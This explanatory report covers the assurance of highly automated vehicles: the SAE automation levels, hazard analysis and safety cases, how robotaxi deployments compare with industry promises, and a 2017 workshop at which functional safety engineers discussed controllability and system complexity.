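# The gap between the car industry's goals for highly automated vehicles and safety engineers' concerns about assuring them

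## What does it mean to assure a vehicle that drives itself?

A highly automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can do all the driving, including watching the road, for at least part of a journey. Car makers and technology companies want to sell such vehicles or run them as taxis. Before they do, someone has to give good reasons for believing that the vehicle is acceptably safe, which engineers call safety assurance. In workshops and interviews since 2016, engineers who do this work have said that their methods, which were developed for cars with drivers, are not yet sufficient to assure vehicles that drive themselves.

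### The levels of automation

"Self-driving" covers very different vehicles. The industry mostly sorts them with a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) defines the levels by who does what in the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them. The task excludes choosing the destination and the route. The table follows the fuller account of the levels in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (2022), a doctoral thesis by Monkhouse, a British automotive safety engineer.

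| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Stepping in when the system fails or reaches its limits | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 Conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited conditions |
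| 4 High | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 Full | System | System | System | Everywhere |

Responsibility for monitoring the road passes from the driver to the system between Level 2 and Level 3. Traffic jam assist, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front, is a Level 2 feature. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American car makers' association, states that the driver must monitor the surroundings and be ready to take control at any time. If a lorry stops ahead while the person behind the wheel is reading a message, that person has neglected their duty at Level 2. At Level 3, the system is responsible for watching the road and braking, and the person only has to stay ready to take over. Monkhouse describes Level 3 as perhaps the most controversial of the six levels for this reason. At Level 4, the person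 no longer has to stay ready, and a manufacturer could leave out the steering wheel and pedals, as in a driverless taxi.

SAE International calls the hardware and software that drives at Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one stretch of road and at Level 3 on the next. They also describe the roles the designers intended, even if people behave differently. SAE International still considers someone the driver if they stop watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. A level therefore does not measure how well a system drives, and a Level 4 vehicle is not necessarily safer than a Level 2 one.

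### The operational design domain

Every automated driving system below Level 5 works only within limits, which engineers call its operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body BSI's vocabulary of automated driving, defines this as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and the kind of road or traffic.

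Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature for motorway traffic jams. Its designers might define its domain as a motorway with clear lane markings, a slow queue and reasonable visibility. When the queue clears, or the car approaches roadworks or fog, the car is about to leave that domain. A Level 3 system has to detect this early enough for a person to take over, and a Level 4 system has to cope without one. Simpler features are often much cruder. Monkhouse points out that adaptive cruise control does nothing to stop a driver from approaching a roundabout with it switched on. Any claim that an automated vehicle is safe applies only within its domain.

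### From a hazard to a safety case

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in a narrow sense. The Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, which reproduces definitions from the main automotive safety standard, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. A fault that makes a car judder every week may carry less risk than one that occurs once in a million journeys and drives the car into people waiting for a bus.

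The way engineers apply these ideas is easiest to follow in a simple system such as conventional cruise control. Varadarajan, Romijn and colleagues (2016) worked through the early stages of the process for one in *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System*. Their system adjusts the throttle to hold the speed the driver sets. It cannot brake, and it disengages when the driver presses the brake or clutch.

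They began by listing what the system has to do, such as delivering the requested power to the wheels and reading the current speed. They then used a list of prompts to ask what would happen if each function were lost, did more or less than intended, worked in the wrong direction, started without being requested, or failed to update. The hazard followed here is unwanted acceleration, which happens when the system delivers more power than the driver requested.

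The harm a hazard can cause depends on where the car is, so the engineers paired each hazard with driving situations such as a motorway, a city road, or snow and ice. They rated each pair for the severity of the possible injuries, for how often cars are in that situation, and for controllability, or how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. Together the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how rigorously engineers must treat the hazard, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. Engineers call this step hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA.

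Unintended acceleration was graded C, mostly because cars spend so much time on motorways and city roads. Varadarajan and colleagues suspected that such grades can be too high, since a malfunction at high speed on a city road is rare even if city driving is common, and they warned that needless strictness costs money. Their argument is doubtful because the grade is meant to set how unlikely engineers must make the malfunction, and lowering it on the assumption that the malfunction is already unlikely would defeat that purpose.

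The engineers followed the grade with a safety goal that the cruise control should not send excess power to the wheels. They also defined a safe state for it to fall back to, "disengaged", in which it no longer controls the throttle. A more detailed safety requirement under that goal calls for a monitor. While the cruise control is active, the monitor compares the throttle command's rate of change with the expected rate in a table for the starting and target speeds. If the two differ considerably, an error signal overrides the normal command, the cruise control disengages, and the driver regains control of the throttle.

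Varadarajan and colleagues tested their model by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault and observing the effect. When they fed the simulated cruise control a speed reading below the car's true speed, the car accelerated; when the reading was too high, the car slowed down. In both runs, the cruise control responded correctly to the wrong reading. The runs confirmed that the hazard was real, but did not show whether the monitor would prevent it. To test that, an engineer would inject the same fault with the monitor in place and check that the cruise control disengages in time. The simulation also covered only straight-line driving at medium speed on dry roads, which limits the conclusions it supports.

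The last step is the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing on United Nations rules, describes it as a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Varadarajan and colleagues stopped before this step, but their material suggests what a safety case would look like. Its main claim would be that the cruise control poses no unreasonable risk of accelerating on its own. Narrower claims would support it, namely that the engineers searched systematically for ways this could happen, that the monitor catches them in time, and that the car is safe once the cruise control has disengaged. Each narrower claim would need evidence, such as the hazard worksheets, the fault-injection results and trials on a test track.

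Laying the argument out like this lets a critic challenge specific points. They can ask whether the prompts missed a cause, whether the expected rates hold on a steep hill, and why a car is safe when its cruise control has just switched itself off. The last question is easy to answer for an ordinary car, because a driver is awake with a foot near the pedals, but the safety case for a car that nobody is driving needs a different answer.

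The work grows quickly with the complexity of the system. Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2019), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, a study for the American road safety regulator, applied the same standard to the electronics that turn a press on the accelerator into power in three types of hybrid car. Their 465-page report sets out eight safety goals and 260 example safety requirements, and for the most complicated of the three designs it lists 1,785 factors that could lead to an unsafe command. They graded uncontrolled propulsion D. The analysts' ratings varied for two other hazards, too little propulsion and too little deceleration, which Becker and colleagues attributed to a lack of objective data. They found crash statistics to support ratings of severity, but no public statistics on controllability. The method therefore relies on professional judgement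 even for a familiar component in a car with a driver, and an automated driving system has to do the driver's work as well.

### How safe is safe enough?

No car is free of risk, so engineers aim for the "absence of unreasonable risk". FAME's *Unreasonable risk* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, gives two definitions. Under the broader one, which comes from ISO 26262, the standard behind the cruise control example, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This is a social judgement without a numerical threshold. Under the definition for automated driving, risk is unreasonable when it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the operational design domain.

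An automated vehicle can be safer than human drivers on average and still pose a risk that many people would call unacceptable. For example, a fleet of automated taxis might kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but occasionally hit a pedestrian whom any sober driver would have seen. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft of a global United Nations regulation required both freedom from unreasonable safety risk and performance at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver.

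The international standard ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1: Vocabulary*, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera with a broken connector. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that a second standard, ISO 21448, covers foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or performance is not good enough for the situation. An example is a working camera that cannot make out a cyclist in fog.

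### Being safe and being shown to be safe

Assurance concerns what people have good grounds to believe about a vehicle's safety, meaning what it will do on the road. Two cruise controls with identical parts and software are equally likely to hurt someone. But if the maker of one has lost its hazard analysis, test results and safety case, an engineer can responsibly approve only the other. A safety case may also look thorough but rest on a false assumption, which gives people unwarranted confidence in the vehicle.

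The rules put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. ISO 26262 refers to the need to provide evidence that safety objectives are met. The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted its global regulation in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer that cannot convincingly show its vehicle is safe has not met this requirement, even if the vehicle is safe.

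When engineers say that nobody can yet assure a certain vehicle, they mean that nobody has adequate grounds for calling it safe when the decision to put it on the road has to be made. They are not saying that the vehicle is dangerous, and it may turn out to be safer than the average driver.

Car makers and technology companies want to deploy highly automated vehicles, and they have serious reasons beyond profit. About 1.3 million people die on the roads each year, according to a World Health Organization estimate that Monkhouse cites, and automation could prevent many of the crashes that human error causes. It could also ease congestion and keep older people mobile. Safety engineers and the academics who work with them share the hope of fewer deaths. But they worry that the established process assumes an alert driver will cope when a failed system switches off, while automation removes this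 driver and adds new kinds of hazard. Many of these engineers work in the same industry (Monkhouse wrote the thesis while working for HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering firm), so the disagreement can exist within a single company. The assurance gap is the difference between the vehicles that the industry wants to deploy and what these engineers can show to be safe.

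## What has the car industry aimed for, and how much has it delivered?

Companies have given much the same reasons for developing self-driving vehicles for more than a decade. They expect these vehicles to prevent crashes, carry people who cannot drive, make travel cheaper and open up a new source of income. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) quotes Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, on "a future without traffic accidents or congestion" in which everyone can use a car. Waymo, which grew out of that project, gave its ultimate goal as taking someone from A to B "anytime, anywhere and in all conditions". That would be Level 5 automation, which no company offers.

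The commercial appeal comes largely from how little it costs to copy a system that works. A veteran of the desert races told Tennant and Stilgoe that a company could put all its billions into getting one car to work, after which "the replication costs are essentially zero". A robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) also saves the driver's wage, but it still costs money to run. 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, a Chinese newspaper report, quotes the finance chief of the robotaxi company Pony.ai as saying that charging, insurance, maintenance, parking and the staff on the ground and in remote centres make up a large part of the cost. Robotaxis also earn nothing while driving empty. According to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard.

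Companies have partly delivered on mobility. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) quotes the head of a San Diego charity for older people, who calls transport "the lifeline of independence for older adults". A person who can walk to the kerb and use an app gains something from a driverless taxi, but someone who uses a wheelchair may not. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) noted that the vehicles on trial in London were not wheelchair accessible, and that operators proposed to run them without a driver who could help people in and out.

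### Promises made between 2015 and 2019

The table compares six dated plans with what happened. Tennant and Stilgoe record the two forecasts by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and the other four plans come from the companies' own announcements.

| Company and date | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Tesla opened rides without safety staff to the public in January 2026, in Austin, Texas |
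| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | No such service opened, and Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022; General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024 |
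| Uber, November 2017 | Up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos between 2019 and 2021 | Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars and somewhat over half a million rides a week in late 2026 |
| Tesla, 2019 | Robotaxis in 2020 | First rides in June 2025, with safety staff in the car |

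None of the five companies kept to its plan. Ford, General Motors and Uber gave up building robotaxis. Uber and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had each already suspended driving after a serious accident. Uber now takes bookings for other companies' cars, including Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta.

These plans were not equally firm. "Up to 20,000" cars is a ceiling, and Musk's statements, one to a journalist and one to investors, were forecasts. It is also hard to tell from a missed date whether the cause was the technology, the money, the regulator or the difficulty of showing that the car was safe. Still, the record suggests that outsiders should not treat a company's launch date as evidence that the engineering will be ready by then.

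Waymo missed its numerical targets but did build the driverless service it had described. Tennant and Stilgoe reported that in early 2021 its driverless cars served a small group of users across about 50 square miles of Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. The service has since grown to many times that size.

### Services with nobody at the wheel

Waymo leads the United States in paid driverless rides and in the number of cities it serves. In October 2026 it had 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, a Reuters story. More than half of them were around San Francisco and in Los Angeles. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of over 1,200 cars around San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver.

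Waymo reported more than half a million rides a week in November, up from over 400,000 in February (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). From the California regulator's data, Hubbard puts Waymo's driverless rides in the state at 1,528,823 in September, or about 357,000 a week, which is consistent with the company's national total.

People still help with these rides remotely. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times for every hundred rides. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" and that "autonomous" is the wrong word for them. The cars are still Level 4 vehicles if they do the driving themselves and can bring themselves to a safe stop, because a remote worker who advises a stopped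 car is not driving it.

Waymo has also had to shrink its service. It began taking passengers on California's freeways (motorways) in November 2025, but halted these rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It then changed its system and gradually brought the rides back from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another closed construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.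 It still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, and its taxis still run on city streets.

Tesla's progress is harder to measure because it has run supervised and unsupervised cars under the same name. The company started in Austin in June 2025 with a handful of cars, each with a safety monitor. Musk planned to have 500 there by the end of that year. 刘 reported that a year after the launch, only about 20 Teslas were running without a monitor, all in Austin, and that Tesla had withdrawn 158 supervised cars from the San Francisco area. Texas then had 42 registered Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymo robotaxis.

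The unsupervised distance then grew quickly, from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) cites a count, based on crowd-sourced and public data, of more than 1,300 vehicles in the fleet by 2 December. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel, which operates in Austin and Dallas. Neither the vehicle count nor Tesla's latest mileage figure separates cars with a monitor from cars without one, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the service is driverless.

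Tesla also sells private owners "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which is a Level 2 feature despite its name.

Several Chinese cities have driverless taxis too. Baidu, which runs one of the largest services there, reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025. Europe was further behind in October 2026. The London Assembly Transport Committee wrote that no fully driverless passenger service had yet opened on the continent, and that several companies hoped to start in London before the end of the year. They need a government permit, which requires the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets.

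### Level 3 in private cars

Car makers have had less success selling self-driving cars to private buyers. Honda leased about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, which at first worked only in dense motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, the model that had introduced it. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its Level 3 system in 2025 before selling any cars with it.

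The economics are poor for a feature that lets drivers take their eyes off the road only in a narrow set of conditions. The buyer pays for extra sensors and backup systems, and the maker takes on responsibility for driving while the feature is in use. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can spread the cost of its sensors over many paying passengers a day. General Motors nevertheless said in October 2025 that it would offer "eyes-off" motorway driving in a Cadillac in 2028.

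### What companies plan next

Waymo's plans are again the most specific. Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that the company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, the same number it mentioned in 2018. It also aimed to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have required doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Both targets come from people familiar with the plans, so they are not public commitments.

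Waymo has been more open about where it plans to operate. When it raised money in February 2026, it was operating in six American metropolitan areas and said the funds would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had reached 15 cities, all in the United States, and listed 15 more American cities as "up next". Adding nine cities in nine months is fast growth, but it is less than half of what Waymo had aimed for. The company has also announced plans for Singapore and Canada.

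Tesla said it would start Cybercab rides in Miami on 10 December 2026, and Musk has talked of a version of its Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals. Kothari notes that the pay package shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation. That is several hundred times the present fleet.

### Why the money matters for safety work

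Robotaxis are expensive to develop and do not yet pay for themselves. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Not all of that loss is Waymo's. Investors put $16 billion into Waymo in February, at a valuation that makes sense only if the company becomes far larger.

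In October Waymo raised another $5 billion, its first debt. Bloomberg reported an interest rate 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. On the full loan, that margin alone is about $260 million a year, due whether or not the cars are allowed on freeways. Waymo's finance chief said the loan would help the company "execute with speed, scale thoughtfully", as quoted in Browning (2026), *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*.

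Competition adds to the hurry. Tennant and Stilgoe found that developers saw themselves as in a race, and being early has advantages. Pony.ai's finance chief told 刘's newspaper that a company with more cars in a city can offer shorter waits, which attract more riders, so its cars spend less time empty. A rival that arrives later with few cars has to compete without these advantages.

Expansion matters for assurance because it creates more safety work, which takes time. A new city or type of road widens the operational design domain, so the safety case needs new evidence. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion in late October that Waymo was completing within a week. That may be safe if the new streets resemble the old ones, but somebody has to check that they do. Reimer makes a similar point about software, which changes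 so often that older miles may not represent the car now on the road.

Rare faults also show up more often in larger fleets. If a fault causes one dangerous event a year among 4,000 cars, it will cause about five a year among 20,000 cars driven in the same way. As the fleet grows, engineers therefore have to find and fix rarer faults just to keep the number of dangerous events from rising.

Commercial pressure can also make companies cautious. A company that expects to operate for decades has a great deal to lose from one bad crash, as Cruise's owners discovered, and investors who want growth have also paid for years of testing. Waymo itself widened the November freeway suspension beyond California. No public evidence shows that it cut its safety work short to meet a target. However, it judged its cars ready to return to freeways in July and, according to the Department of Motor Vehicles,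 they kept entering construction zones despite the changes it had made.

Companies also have some choice about who checks their work. Tesla runs the vast majority of its robotaxis in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less than other states do. In California, Waymo must now show that its corrections work before its driverless cars can return to the freeway.

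## What did safety engineers say at the 2017 workshop?

In March 2017, seven months after Ford announced its plan for cars without steering wheels, 41 engineers and academics spent about four hours discussing how to assure the safety of such vehicles. They were functional safety experts, practitioners and development engineers, so their work centred on malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and on ISO 26262, the standard for those malfunctions. Monkhouse, Habli and colleagues (2017) published the results in a six-page conference paper, *Why functional safety experts worry about automotive systems having increasing autonomy*, and Monkhouse described them again in the 2022 thesis. The participants thought that hazard analysis would have to cover much more than it did and that engineers could not use controllability unchanged. They also thought automated vehicles would depend on so many other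 systems that it would be hard to say where one system ended.

### How the workshop ran

The workshop was part of a functional safety conference run by IQPC, an events company. Most participants came from automotive suppliers and universities. The organisers split them into five groups to discuss four topics: the scope of ISO 26262, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), controllability, and safety concepts, which are plans for keeping a vehicle safe when something goes wrong.

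The groups followed the World Café format, in which people talk in small groups around tables, then change tables and take ideas from one conversation into the next. Siddartha Khastgir, one of the paper's five authors, was a contact for a different workshop, and the invitation to it, Automotive IQ's *Objective Approach to Hazard Analysis of Automated Systems in Vehicles* (2017), gives an idea of the timing. The schedule was four rounds of 25 minutes, with a change of tables after the first and third, and a final "harvest" discussion for everyone.

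This format collects many ideas in an afternoon, but it also lets ideas spread between groups. If all five groups raised the same worry, that would not amount to five independent findings, because one persuasive person could have raised it at each table.

The organisers also gave a briefing before the discussion, covering controllability, the unstated assumptions in ISO 26262, and how much control drivers give up as automation increases. They then introduced two well-known papers on people and automation, one by Bainbridge and one by Parasuraman and Riley. Bainbridge's 1983 paper is known for the argument that automation leaves people with the hardest parts of a job while taking away the practice they need to do them. The participants had therefore heard a case against relying on the driver before anyone asked them about it.

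### From transcripts to themes

Monkhouse and the other authors studied the groups' transcripts with thematic analysis, a standard way of finding patterns in what people say or write. An analyst reads the material and gives each relevant passage a short label, or code. The analyst then groups related codes into candidate themes, checks these against the transcripts, and rewords, merges or drops any that do not fit. Each final theme is a statement about the material.

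One participant said that "controllability needs to be thought of differently" when a driver shares the driving with a system. Others mentioned the events leading up to a hazard and the longer "time to get driver back in the loop". An analyst might code these remarks as "old concept does not fit", "lead-up matters" and "slow return to driving", and group all three under a theme about controllability and automation.

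The method is good at showing the range of concerns in a group and the reasons people give for them. It does not measure how many people hold each concern, and Monkhouse gives no counts, so a theme could reflect a view that nearly all 41 people shared or a point that a few of them made well. The themes also depend on the analyst's judgement, and another analyst might group the same material differently. Researchers often guard against this by having a second person code the material or by asking participants to check the themes, but Monkhouse's account of the workshop mentions neither.

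The thesis sets out eleven themes in two groups, with two themes belonging to both. One group is about the need for a new model of risk. The other is about interactive complexity, which arises when the parts of a system can affect each other in ways its designers didn't plan or foresee.

| Theme | What the participants thought | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Controllability and automated systems | The present idea of controllability needs changing, and the level of automation affects it further | Risk |
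| 7. Expanding notion of controllability | It should cover the driver, other road users and the system itself | Risk |
| 14. Multi-level HARA | Engineers need hazard analyses at several levels, covering vehicle, driver and environment | Both |
| 15. Complexity and HARA | Parts of the analysis will stay the same, but complexity will affect how well it works | Both |
| 1. Adaptive and learning technology | Safety is hard to demonstrate when algorithms adapt or learn | Complexity |
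| 3. Complex interactions | Links to roads and other systems, including old ones, blur the system's boundaries | Complexity |
| 4. Complexity of testing | There are very many uses to test, in a complicated environment | Complexity |
| 5. Structured testing | Engineers need layers of checks that use different methods | Complexity |
| 8. Transition of control | Handing control between system and driver adds complexity and uncertainty | Complexity |
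| 9. Vehicle-level safety concepts | Safety plans must cover links to roads and to vehicles with other levels of automation | Complexity |
| 12. Safety assurance | Engineers must design and assure a system made up of other systems | Complexity |

Themes 2, 10, 11 and 13 fall outside these two groups. None of the eleven themes is about the law. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) wrote in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Highly Automated Driving Safety* that legislators would have to adapt the rules for approving vehicles, but they cited other researchers for this, not the workshop.

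### Hazard analysis beyond a single car

The hazard analysis of the cruise control described earlier started from a list of functions and the ways each could malfunction. The participants accepted this approach but thought the analysis should also cover harm from a system that does exactly what its designers intended. This is difficult because somebody first has to write down what the system should do in every situation. One participant objected that "the specification of the correct function cannot contain a complete description of the world". Another asked, "what does it mean for an autonomous system to fail?"

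The second question is practical. A cruise control that accelerates without a command has clearly failed, because it is specified to hold the set speed. But suppose an automated car stops behind a parked delivery van and waits for it to move. No part is broken, and the car has followed a sensible rule against crossing into the opposite lane. Engineers can call this a failure only if they have an idea of good driving that goes beyond the rule.

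Participants also wanted the analysis to cover more people. If a car brakes hard for no reason, an engineer would normally consider the effect on the car's own driver. Participants thought that if the brakes are under automatic control, the engineer should also consider the people in the car behind. Their chance of avoiding a crash may depend on whether the two cars can exchange messages, which could change from one journey to the next.

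The number of ratings then multiplies. For illustration, an analysis with 20 hazards and 30 driving situations has 600 pairs to rate. Rating each pair once with a person in control and once with the system in control takes 1,200 ratings. Considering the car's occupants, people in other vehicles and pedestrians separately raises the total to 3,600. Engineers could dismiss many of these combinations quickly, but they would have to think of them first. In 2020 Monkhouse and colleagues described ordinary hazard analysis as desk work with large spreadsheets and "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability". They wrote that the workshop had cast doubt on whether engineers could still do this effectively and in time for highly automated, connected vehicles.

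The participants also saw a problem in dividing up the work, which they called a "sphere of influence" challenge. A supplier analysing a braking system has to make assumptions about the car that will contain it. The car maker makes assumptions about the road, and the company supplying roadside equipment makes assumptions about how cars will respond to it. For example, a car maker might assume that a roadside transmitter always reports lane closures, while the transmitter's supplier assumes that cars use its messages only as advice and detect cones themselves. Even if both companies complete a careful analysis, a car could still enter a closed lane when a message fails to arrive.

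According to Monkhouse, a safety case for such a system should reconcile these assumptions, as happens in aerospace but not usually in the car industry. The participants doubted that divided responsibility would work in some cases, such as a road train, a convoy of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate their movements. If several manufacturers built the vehicles, each could analyse its own, but the danger might lie in the convoy's rules about which vehicle brakes first or how one leaves. The participants suggested analysing these rules for hazards, as engineers had done when the M42 motorway in England became a "smart motorway".

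These are the workshop's most useful findings, because the participants described how each problem would arise and what engineers might do about it. The briefing also influenced them less than it did the findings on controllability. But they may reflect where the participants worked, because suppliers spend much of their time making assumptions about other companies' products. A robotaxi developer that designs the driving system, chooses the car and runs the service has to make fewer of these assumptions, although it still shares the road with other users.

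### Control, and handing it back

For one round of discussion, the organisers showed the participants a diagram from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a British consortium whose 1994 guidelines introduced controllability to the industry. The diagram shows the driver as part of a loop that continually senses and corrects what the car is doing. The participants felt that controllability is "massively impacted by greater autonomy". They said that, besides the driver's skill, engineers would need to consider the driver's mental and emotional state, other road users, the level of automation, road conditions, local driving habits, and which function had failed.

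Theme 7, the call to consider other road users, was largely compatible with MISRA's existing definition of controllability as the ability of "persons in harm's way" to react correctly and in time. Those people can include a cyclist who swerves or a driver behind who brakes. The participants' criticism was aimed more at the habit of concentrating on the car's own driver than at the definition. Their proposal to include the system's own ability to avoid harm went beyond the definition, which is about people.

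Participants widely agreed that the moment when the system hands control back to a person is critical to safety. Many said that once a person has given up control, the system should not ask them to take it back, particularly when safety depends on a quick and correct response. Participants also compared the problem of knowing who is in control to mode confusion in aviation, in which a pilot misunderstands what the automation is doing. In a car, the driver might think the system is steering just after it has stopped doing so.

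Designers who followed this advice could not build a Level 3 system, which relies on a person to take over. Monkhouse connects the participants' view with a proposal by the researchers Seppelt and Trent to replace the six levels with two kinds of driving, neither of which matches Level 3. In shared driving, the system helps but the human remains responsible for safety. In delegated driving, the system does the whole task and nobody expects the human to step in to keep the car safe.

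The case for banning takeover requests is strongest when the car will crash unless someone takes the wheel within a few seconds. Its safety then depends on a person whom the system has encouraged to do something else. A car could instead make a non-urgent request as it approaches the end of its operational design domain, and pull over safely if nobody responds. Its safety would then not depend on the driver's response, which would bring it close to Level 4. In Monkhouse's summary, the objection applies particularly when safety relies on that response, so it does not necessarily rule out this design. Honda and Mercedes-Benz did not treat the objection as decisive, since both later offered Level 3 cars.

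This is also the finding that the briefing is most likely to have influenced. The organisers had just presented research on what goes wrong when people work with automation, so the participants' distrust of handovers is unsurprising. Their distrust may still be right, but experiments with drivers are better evidence for it than the workshop is.

### Systems without clear boundaries

ISO 26262 first appeared in 2011, but its principles date from the 1990s. One participant recalled that vehicle systems at that time were "rather well defined", belonged to the manufacturer and were "self-contained". Another concluded that the standard was written for "simple" systems and did not cater for complex or autonomous ones. They were discussing the first edition. A second edition replaced it in 2018.

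The participants had come to see the car as part of a "system of systems", a set of separately built systems that work together, rather than as a self-contained product. They expected it to exchange information with other vehicles, roadside equipment and remote computers. Some of these would be old. An engineer might design a car's braking decisions to the strictest safety grade, ASIL D, and then find that they rely on a roadside sign that nobody designed to any grade. Engineers would have to upgrade the sign, check its information another way or design the car to be safe without it.

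Monkhouse notes that learning algorithms are opaque. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. But a system that recognises cars from a camera may have learned from pictures with and without cars, and no line of its code specifies what a car looks like. Learning algorithms can also fit their training pictures too closely and then do badly on new ones. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, its test results come from an earlier version.

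The participants called for testing in several layers and by more than one method, but they did not estimate how much testing would be enough. Engineers distinguish between verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the finished system is right for its real use. A car could pass every verification test and still be unsafe if its specification left out a hazard such as a mattress on the motorway. Simulation can cover far more situations than a test track can, but its results depend on how well the simulated world matches the real one, which track and road tests help to check.

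The participants also thought it reasonable for the public to expect far fewer accidents as automation increases, particularly since car owners would probably pay extra for it. Monkhouse thought this expectation might clash with the hazards of a complex new technology. Research that Monkhouse and colleagues cited in 2020 suggests that people would not accept self-driving vehicles that were only as safe as human drivers, but would tolerate ones four or five times safer.

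Some of the workshop's view of the future looks dated. The participants talked about convoys and connected roads, but none of the eleven themes covers the remote staff on whom today's robotaxis depend. Their general point about links beyond the vehicle applies to these staff too, since an engineer assessing a robotaxi has to ask what happens when the connection drops or a remote worker misreads the scene.

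### How much weight the workshop can bear

The organisers were not neutral about the central question. Three of them had written a 2015 paper on controllability in autonomous vehicles. In the University of York thesis *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), Monkhouse recalled that doubts about the driver-in-control assumption were what "finally persuaded me to take the plunge" and start a doctorate. Monkhouse also reported sharing many of the participants' worries. Researchers usually study problems they already think are important, so this does not discredit the workshop. But the organisers chose controllability as a topic and briefed participants on its weaknesses, so the appearance of a theme about those weaknesses is weak evidence. The participants' detailed reasons are more informative.

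The choice of participants also limits what the workshop can show. They were all attending a functional safety conference, so they probably knew the limits of ISO 26262 better than most engineers, but they may also have seen automated driving mainly through that standard. Most worked for suppliers or universities, so the thesis contains little about car makers' own views. The views of 41 people at one event also cannot show how common these worries were in the industry.

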